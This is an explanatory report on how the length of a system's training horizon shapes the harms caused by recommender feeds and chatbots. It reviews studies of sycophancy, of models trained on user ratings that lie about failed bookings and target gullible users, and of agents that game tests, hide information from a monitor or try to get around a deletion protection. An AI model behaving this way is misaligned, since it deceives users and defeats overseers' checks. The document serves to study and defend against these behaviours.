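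A later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Some participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

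| Measure | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. That is a small shift for one person but a considerable one for a seven-week change of feed.

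The results show that the ranking as a whole changed people's opinions, but they don't show that chasing engagement caused the change. The ranked feed showed posts with far more likes, 13,212 on average against 2,781. It also showed more conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans. Ranking by engagement might explain this, but so might other choices by the platform. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences.

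### Why some experiments find nothing

The X experiment partly explains the null results at Meta. People who switched to X's ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing in a chronological feed. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for participants who had never switched. Most Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed before the 2020 experiment began. Turning the ranking off for three months couldn't undo whatever influence it had already had on their friends, follows and opinions.

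This explanation is uncertain because the researchers randomised which feed people moved to but not which feed they had started with, and people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to a ranked one. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference, but unmeasured traits such as a desire for control could still explain it.

The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Neither experiment found an effect on partisanship or on hostility towards the other party, which change slowly. The effects on X appeared in opinions about current events, which people may hold less firmly.

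Guess and colleagues report that a chronological feed showed Facebook users fewer uncivil posts than the ranked feed did, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Any effects of these changes could have cancelled out.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes an experiment run during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension identified posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved only those posts up or down. After ten days, seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about 2 points colder. The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect hostility, but it doesn't show how much X's own ranking does so, because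 the researchers decided which posts to move.

All of these experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, which limits the harm they can detect. If ranking by engagement rewards politicians and journalists for writing angrier posts, those posts reach people with chronological feeds too, so comparing the two groups would miss much of the harm.

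### Recommenders with longer horizons

Not all ad and feed systems have short horizons anymore. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), by Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google, describes an RL system that chose among millions of YouTube videos. Training credited each recommendation with the user's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours, so a video could earn reward by leading someone to watch several others. The team tested the system on live YouTube traffic.

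Later systems optimise for longer-term outcomes. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) presents a podcast recommender at Spotify that optimises listening over months. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Qingpeng Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that uses RL to minimise the total time between a user's visits over many sessions, so a video shown today can receive credit because the user opens the app again tomorrow.

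Companies have a commercial reason to make this change. A misleading headline may get a click but annoy the user, and training a system only on clicks does nothing to discourage such headlines. Training on return visits does discourage them, which could make the system better for users in the same way as Google's reduction in ads. But it also creates the incentive seen in the simulations of preference change, since a user with a stronger habit returns sooner. The YouTube, Spotify and Kuaishou studies report gains in viewing, listening or return visits, but these measures can't distinguish satisfied users from compulsive ones.

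Maystre and colleagues say the industry usually optimises short-term measures, so many recommenders probably remain close to the simple click predictor. Others combine several models, some trained on immediate reactions and some on later ones. An outsider therefore can't infer a system's training horizon just from knowing that it recommends videos.

### Addictive design in court

Lawsuits and investigations over "addictive design" cover the ranking model and much else, including autoplay and infinite scroll. People design these features, and companies can judge them by their long-term effects.

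In March 2026 a Los Angeles civil jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Half of the award was compensation, and Meta was responsible for 70% of that half. The other half was punitive, because the jury found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud (The Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

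The plaintiff blamed recommendation algorithms, autoplay and constant notifications for worsening her depression and body dysmorphia. A verdict on the design as a whole can't show how much the algorithms contributed, let alone whether their time horizon mattered.

Some evidence suggests that Meta itself was looking years ahead. The News International's *'Addictive by design': Meta, YouTube found liable in historic verdict* describes testimony that the company prioritised young users because they were more likely to stay on the platform for years. One internal document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. A company with these priorities could act as an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, by keeping whichever version of a model brings the most teenagers back.

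Several other US cases have ended without a ruling on the allegations. In August Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory and agreed to change how its apps work for teenagers, as CNA reported in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The second Los Angeles trial also ended in settlements. Thousands of lawsuits remain, and the companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled users about data privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). That finding did not address whether the design was addictive.

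European regulators have so far reached only preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). NL Times' *"Addictive design"* (2026) reports that the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook in July.

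In a further preliminary finding in November, the Commission said it believes TikTok's "For You" feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image. The algorithm counts each video a user watches or likes as a sign of interest and recommends more like it. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to stop this, because the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to the user's request. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time as a criterion and rely more on what users say they want.

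If the Commission is right, TikTok could show more weight-loss videos to someone who can't stop watching them, without any part of the system planning to worsen an eating disorder. TikTok calls the claims fundamentally inaccurate and says it gives users direct control over their feeds, according to Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*. The Commission has not made a final decision.

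### Harm without resistance

Even a small effect can matter on a platform with a billion users. If its feed seriously harmed one user in 1,000, that would be a million people. Skewed job ads can affect people who never know they missed anything, even if no advertiser intends it.

None of these systems acted to stop people from changing it. When Google halved the number of ads on mobile search, its click predictor had no objective that depended on keeping the old number. The opposition to changing TikTok's recommender comes from the company, which has lawyers, a public relations staff and a reason to care about next year's revenue. Companies can keep a harmful metric in use for years, but courts and regulators know whom to fine and can order a change. If an AI system hid its behaviour or copied itself elsewhere, people could no longer simply change the software.

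Correcting a feed may not undo its effects on people who have already used it. In the X experiment, people who switched off the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had followed while using it, and their political opinions didn't shift back.

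## Can training on immediate approval make a language model manipulative?

Training a chatbot for immediate approval can change what it tells people because, unlike a feed that chooses among posts people have already written, a chatbot writes its own replies.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to spend their savings on opening a candle shop. An honest reply points out that the plan leaves out rent, and 60% of users give it a thumbs-up. A flattering reply calls the plan inspired, and 70% of users approve. RL on these ratings favours the flattering reply, because users rate it long before the shop fails.

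The effect can be much larger than the ten-point difference suggests. If developers use the usual KL penalty for departing from the original model, the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty is

P(reply) ∝ Q(reply) × exp(r/β)

where Q is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model flattered 10% of the time and β is 0.02, the difference in approval multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁵, or about 148. The trained model then flatters 94% of the time.

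This calculation includes no reward after the rating, so the model needs no plan to win the user over. People approve of some replies that don't serve them well, so the model becomes sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

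OpenAI trains such updates partly by RL with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

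A modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores the honest reply about the candle shop at 0.70 and the flattering one at 0.65, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.60 and 0.70. The flattering reply gets the higher total once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. OpenAI's accounts don't specify the real weights or how much each change contributed.

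OpenAI's standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because users had responded well. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new training signal, since both relied on whether people liked the replies.

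On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems such as deception, even when user trials went well.

In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This would lengthen the training horizon. It should help if people eventually tire of flattery, as Google's users tired of poor ads, but they may not.

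### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

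The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single interaction with a sycophantic model, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests this was partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

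Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. If they do return, a company that trains its model on return visits instead of thumbs-up ratings will still reward flattery. Long-term satisfaction would be a better target only if the company could measure whether the advice helped, for example by asking months later whether the user and their friend were speaking again. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so they can't show how many friendships suffered.

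### Singling out users who can be gamed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of repeatedly training a model on user ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

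The researchers averaged the ratings in each conversation and used that average to reinforce or discourage all its replies together. But the conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the training horizon was still very short.

| Setting | Turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | 1 | Encourage harmful habits |
| Booking a trip or event | 2 | Claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
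| Advice on a risky action | 2 | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user to go ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree with the user, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to replace the stock without anyone noticing.

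At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. To make the test more realistic, the researchers then made only some users in the personal-problems setting "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to the rest.

This kind of targeting doesn't require foresight. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate them 3 and 7. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone honest advice earns an average rating of 6.96, and encouraging everyone earns 3.12. Encouraging only the gameable users earns 7.04. That barely changes the company's average from 6.96, but it raises each gameable user's rating by 4 points, which gives training a clear signal. A contextual bandit could learn the same policy,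 since it only has to choose an action that suits the current user.

The model had a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Targeting also emerged when the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. In another test, the model could identify gameable users only from what they said during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% with other users.

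Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to prevent the harmful behaviour in the personal-problems setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped falsely claiming success and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

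The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of gameable users is enough to cause the problem. They also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

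Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to 10 turns and found no significant increase in harm over one or two turns. This is only weak evidence that a longer horizon makes no difference, because the training was unstable and probably didn't optimise well over that many turns.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Businesses and politicians could train a model to win over an audience without asking for ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, and were told to stay truthful. For each item, 20 simulated people compared two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained each model to produce messages like the winner. In one version, the model also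 learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

Each message faced a single vote, so no customer could return a faulty product and no voter could discover a false claim later. The trained models became modestly more persuasive. Qwen's posts, for instance, beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. A separate language model checked the messages for problems, with these results for the version of the training that included the audience's thoughts:

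| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

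One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

El and Zou's abstract reports relative increases, which make the effects sound larger. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, and its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more deceptive pitches per 1,000. Llama's posts won more votes after training but contained less disinformation. When the researchers gave the simulated audience demographic profiles instead of personal biographies, populism and sales misrepresentation still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't.

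The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they saw only the descriptions and didn't use the products. A shop that depends on repeat customers has a reason to avoid false claims, so a longer horizon could make a system more honest in this case.

The sales results matter for advertising inside chat assistants. Unlike a system that only selects ads, an assistant that writes its own recommendations can say anything about the product, and it may remember what users have said about their health or debts. If a company trained it on clicks or purchases, false claims like the silicone one could earn reward, and the model could learn which users to target with them. El and Zou's experiment provides evidence only for the false claims, while the evidence for targeting comes from Williams and colleagues' simulated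 users.

El and Zou also found that OpenAI's service for customising its models rejected their election data, but they met no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

### Harm that builds up round by round

A model can also become more harmful during use, without further training. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues called this *in-context reward hacking*. In their best-known example, GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote a Twitter post to make it more engaging, starting each time from its previous version, and the posts became more toxic.

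Each revision aims only to make the next post more engaging. If slightly ruder wording is slightly more engaging, the next round starts from a ruder post, and the wording can eventually become so rude that nobody would have accepted it in a single step. The feed loops in earlier sections worked through retraining or changes in users, but this one works through the model's own previous output.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated the Twitter test with four models. For each series of n posts, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the round number and toxicity:

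κ = (C − D) / (n(n−1)/2)

C is the number of pairs in which the later post is more toxic, and D is the number in which it is less toxic. For four posts with toxicity scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15, C is 5 and D is 1, so κ is 0.67. The researchers counted toxicity as growing whenever κ was above zero.

They also tested a safeguard, LCO, in which the model first lists safety rules for the task. It then writes several candidate responses and combines or rewrites them, and another model selects one that balances safety and effectiveness. The table shows how often toxicity grew.

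| Model | No safeguard | Prompt to put safety first | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 70% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 35% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 70% | 53% |

If toxicity varied only at random, it would grow in about half of the series, and LCO brought all four models close to that level or below it. But a simple safety prompt did better on two of them. The measure counts a tiny rise in toxicity the same as a large one. GPT-3.5 rated how engaging the posts were, so the test doesn't show what real readers would have preferred. All four models are old by 2026 standards.

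The same study found in-context reward hacking in simulated tasks with software tools. One agent had to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. When the software blocked the deletion of a protected item, the agent tried to change the item's status to get around the protection. LCO cut the share of GPT-4's runs with unsafe behaviour from 22% to 7%, although the share with LCO was 0.7% in a separate comparison in the paper. In one test, a typical version of LCO needed about 24 model calls per task, compared with about 5 without LCO.

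### Manipulation or side effect?

A side effect is a consequence that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. When the booking assistant claims that a failed booking went through, the false claim earns the good rating, so it isn't a side effect. The user's night without a hotel room is a side effect, because it comes after the rating. Similarly, GPT-4o's flattery probably earned approval directly, while any quarrel it prolonged didn't affect the reward.

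The sales pitches and Twitter posts are harder to classify. The claim about silicone may have won customers itself, or it may have accompanied a livelier style that did. Llama's posts became more popular and less false, so a model doesn't have to spread falsehoods to win. If readers respond to something in a toxic post other than its rudeness, the toxicity is a side effect rather than a means to engagement.

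If manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits people's judgement, the false booking claims and the encouragement of gullible users both qualify, whatever goes on inside the model. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering also requires an incentive to change the user for the sake of later reward, which a conversation with one reply can't provide. The setting with risky actions comes close to meeting this condition, because the first reply makes the user more likely to act, and users who have acted rate the second reply higher. So even a horizon of two replies can create an incentive to influence what someone does.

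Williams and colleagues prefer the term *feedback gaming* because they think their models mostly exploited flaws in how users give ratings. They reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to people, such as changes in their values.

A stricter definition of manipulation requires intent. To look for intent, Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent.

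Like a deceptively aligned system, these models can give people false beliefs and still pass safety tests, but they don't need to recognise a test to do so. The chatbot that targets gameable users passes because the tests include few of them. It isn't rewarded for hiding this behaviour, so testers who include such users should be able to see it, although Williams and colleagues found that automated judges often missed the subtler steering.

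## Does shortening the horizon prevent harmful plans, and at what cost?

Training an agent only on immediate results removes its reason to plan ahead, even for good purposes. For example, a programming agent that earns a separate reward for each edit has no reason to spend an hour reorganising a file to make later edits faster. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that reinforces one step at a time but can still produce agents that do long tasks. An overseer provides the foresight by judging how useful each action will be later.

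The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, designed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. In a multi-step hack, an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan with at least two steps that are each necessary but not enough alone. MONA doesn't address single-step hacks such as sycophancy, where one flattering reply earns the reward.

### How MONA works

In ordinary RL, training favours the action a in situation s that has the highest value of

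r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the discounted reward that the agent can expect later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term with a forecast:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer could be a person, a committee or another AI model, but the estimate mustn't depend on the action's actual outcome.

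Suppose an agent runs a company's customer support, and its reward is next month's score in a satisfaction survey. It can take one of two actions:

| Action | Reward next month | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Write better help pages | 6 | 6 |
| Change which customers receive the survey | 9 | 0 |

Ordinary RL reinforces the second action, changing the mailing list, because it leads to a higher score, while MONA reinforces the first. Under MONA, changing the mailing list gets no approval because the overseer can't see how it would help, even if the overseer doesn't realise that the agent is rigging the survey. The usual remedy for reward hacking, correcting the reward after someone notices a problem, fails if nobody notices.

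Farquhar and colleagues explain the difference using *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could increase the agent's reward. To find these incentives, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for paths from the agent's action to its reward. The agent has a control incentive over everything along such a path. In the example, the mailing list affects who answers the survey, which affects the score. Ordinary RL reinforces the action based on that score, so the agent has a control incentive over the survey. MONA doesn't, so this path no longer creates that incentive.

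The paper's main theorem generalises this. When a MONA agent acts, it has a control incentive over the situation its action immediately produces and over the reward and approval for that action, but not over later situations or rewards. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over all situations and rewards until the task ends.

The proof uses only the arrows in the diagram, so the result depends on the diagram being right. If later events affected the approval, the diagram would need another arrow and the incentive would return. Even if the diagram is right, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

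### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings where they knew what the hack would look like. Both methods used the same rewards in the first two settings, but only ordinary RL let the reward for a later step reinforce an earlier one.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended on the share of tests it passed.

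Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the program passes 60% of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Under ordinary RL, the total reward is 0.69 with thorough tests and 1.09 with trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the score for the tests, which contributes 0.09 in both cases, so training doesn't favour trivial tests.

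The researchers ran the training ten times with each method. Ordinary RL produced agents that scored better on the tests they wrote themselves but worse on good tests the researchers had held back. After about 500 training steps, one of these agents had to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

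The test was somewhat artificial because the model could already solve such problems. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, and they believe this subtly affected its learning.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. Gemini first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that discussed nationality. The researchers had biased the correct answers so that nationality predicted them every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted them 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

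Over five runs with each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4 and the ordinary RL agents scored higher. Both types of agent almost never triggered the monitor. The ordinary RL agents had learned to pass on the applicant's nationality in a form that the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The ordinary RL agents then did much worse, while the MONA agents' performance barely changed.

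The experiment shows that training on the final decision can produce hidden communication between steps, but it does not show that the monitor's penalty caused it. In one version, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for discussing nationality, and the ordinary RL agent still concealed it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a much simpler agent on a 4×4 grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, earning 1 for each. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01, so an intended solution of 6 steps would earn 0.94, while a hack of 20 steps would earn 1.80.

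Here, the researchers could vary the planning horizon from one step to the full task of up to 50 steps. They based the approval on a calculation of how well an ideal agent would do from each position. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent didn't hack. As they lengthened the horizon, it hacked from more starting positions. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

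The safe horizon also depended on how hard it was to block the camera. When blocking it took several boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without hacking. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a horizon was safe only if gaining control took long enough.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a small neural network over ten trials and got the same result. They also started MONA training with an agent that always hacked, and it unlearned the behaviour. This suggests that MONA can remove a hack an agent has already learned, as well as stop it from discovering one.

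However, a longer training horizon doesn't always lead to the most profitable hack. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

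### Approval based on outcomes

An overseer might want to see how an action turns out before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The hacking returned, even though the agent still trained on one step at a time. The agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality, although the fixed model was not told it.

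By Carlsmith's definition, this lengthened the training horizon, because a decision made after the summary now affected whether training reinforced the summary. Training stays myopic only if the approval comes from a forecast that the outcome can't influence.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways to produce approval from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help.
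2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The AI finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary RL.

The safer methods also restrict the agent more, since under the first method the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer's own plan. The third method can still let a hack through, because traders in a prediction market might notice a hidden clue in a loan summary, correctly forecast a high reward and never tell the overseer why.

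Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test what happens when the approval is less than ideal. In Farquhar and colleagues' released results, the agent trained with ordinary RL hacked 91.5% of the time, and the MONA agent with ideal approval never did. Heath reused these figures without retraining the agents, so this is not an independent replication.

In new runs, Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple learned models. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would lead to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

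This gives little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might produce an agent that does the task properly or one that blocks the camera.

### What MONA can't prevent

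In the programming task, the agent could also write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA does not protect against this, because the whole hack fits into one step.

Its protection therefore depends on the size of a step. An overseer can probably judge a step that is a single line of code, but the agent could fit a complicated scheme inside a step that is an entire program. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely below the size at which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous. They acknowledge that this could severely constrain a highly capable system.

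The MONA paper cannot prove that a myopic agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. The first step of a hack might earn a high reward for another reason, and the agent could then exploit the opportunity it had created by accident. The paper considers this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because a long plan that looks good but is secretly harmful is hard to find by luck. An agent might also hack because of a tendency it acquired before reinforcement learning (RL), since MONA only stops RL from encouraging such hacks.

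A slightly longer horizon can also make performance worse, as in the earlier example with a reward of 50 followed by a loss of 50. In the paper's version, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, and one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. In general, though, the researchers expect a longer horizon to improve performance and increase hacking.

### What it costs

MONA blocks harmful plans that the overseer can't understand, but its main drawback is that it also blocks excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant, but an overseer asked to approve it in advance would probably have rejected it.

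MONA training doesn't limit an agent to human ability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, an ideally trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as that expert. The agent can consider every possible action and choose the one that leaves the expert in the best position, while an imitator only copies the expert's choice. If the approval perfectly forecast the best possible future, the agent would be optimal. But nobody can supply such a forecast for most useful tasks, and if the original reward were flawed, the forecast could lead the agent to the hack.

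How much a shorter horizon hurts performance depends on how well the reward measures what people want. In Go, the reward is for winning, which is exactly the goal, so the surprising moves that ordinary RL finds are an advantage. In the programming task, the reward was flawed, so the agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. Nobody has measured the effect on performance in a long, realistic task where some surprising plans are good and others are harmful.

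Developers can also choose an intermediate horizon, where the agent plans for the next M steps and relies on an overseer's approval for everything after that. Unlike a discount factor, this cutoff gives later rewards no direct weight. This approach could suit a programming agent that can safely plan its next few edits but needs the overseer to judge the project as a whole.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could still find and correct most reward hacking by monitoring. They thought MONA might become necessary once agents could hide their reward hacking. They made an exception for safety properties so important that developers can't accept even rare hidden failures. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, since the behaviour that survives may be the behaviour the monitor can't detect.

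### Does approval bring the problem back?

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes reinforcement learning (RL) much harder without a clear gain in safety. An overseer who has to judge each action in advance must predict everything that makes it useful. For AlphaGo, that would mean understanding why each move was good, whereas ordinary RL needs only the result of the game.

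Ngo also showed that the difference between myopic and ordinary training can be superficial. For any approval score M, there is a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

that makes the same behaviour optimal for an agent that plans ahead. Here s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in it. Suppose a builder's overseer gives 8 points for ordering bricks and 10 for laying them once they arrive. With γ = 0.9, the equivalent reward for ordering is 8 − 9 = −1. The agent that plans ahead adds the 9 discounted points it expects from the next step, so it also values ordering at 8. If planning years ahead helps one agent choose well, it helps the other too.

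Myopic training can produce an agent that thinks far ahead, like the AI in Carlsmith's example that helps its owner earn a billion dollars one step at a time. The 2023 essay *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways a system could become non-myopic, including through objectives that depend on estimates of future consequences. Carlsmith raises a related concern that rewarding short tasks for their long-term value could give a model goals that extend beyond its training.

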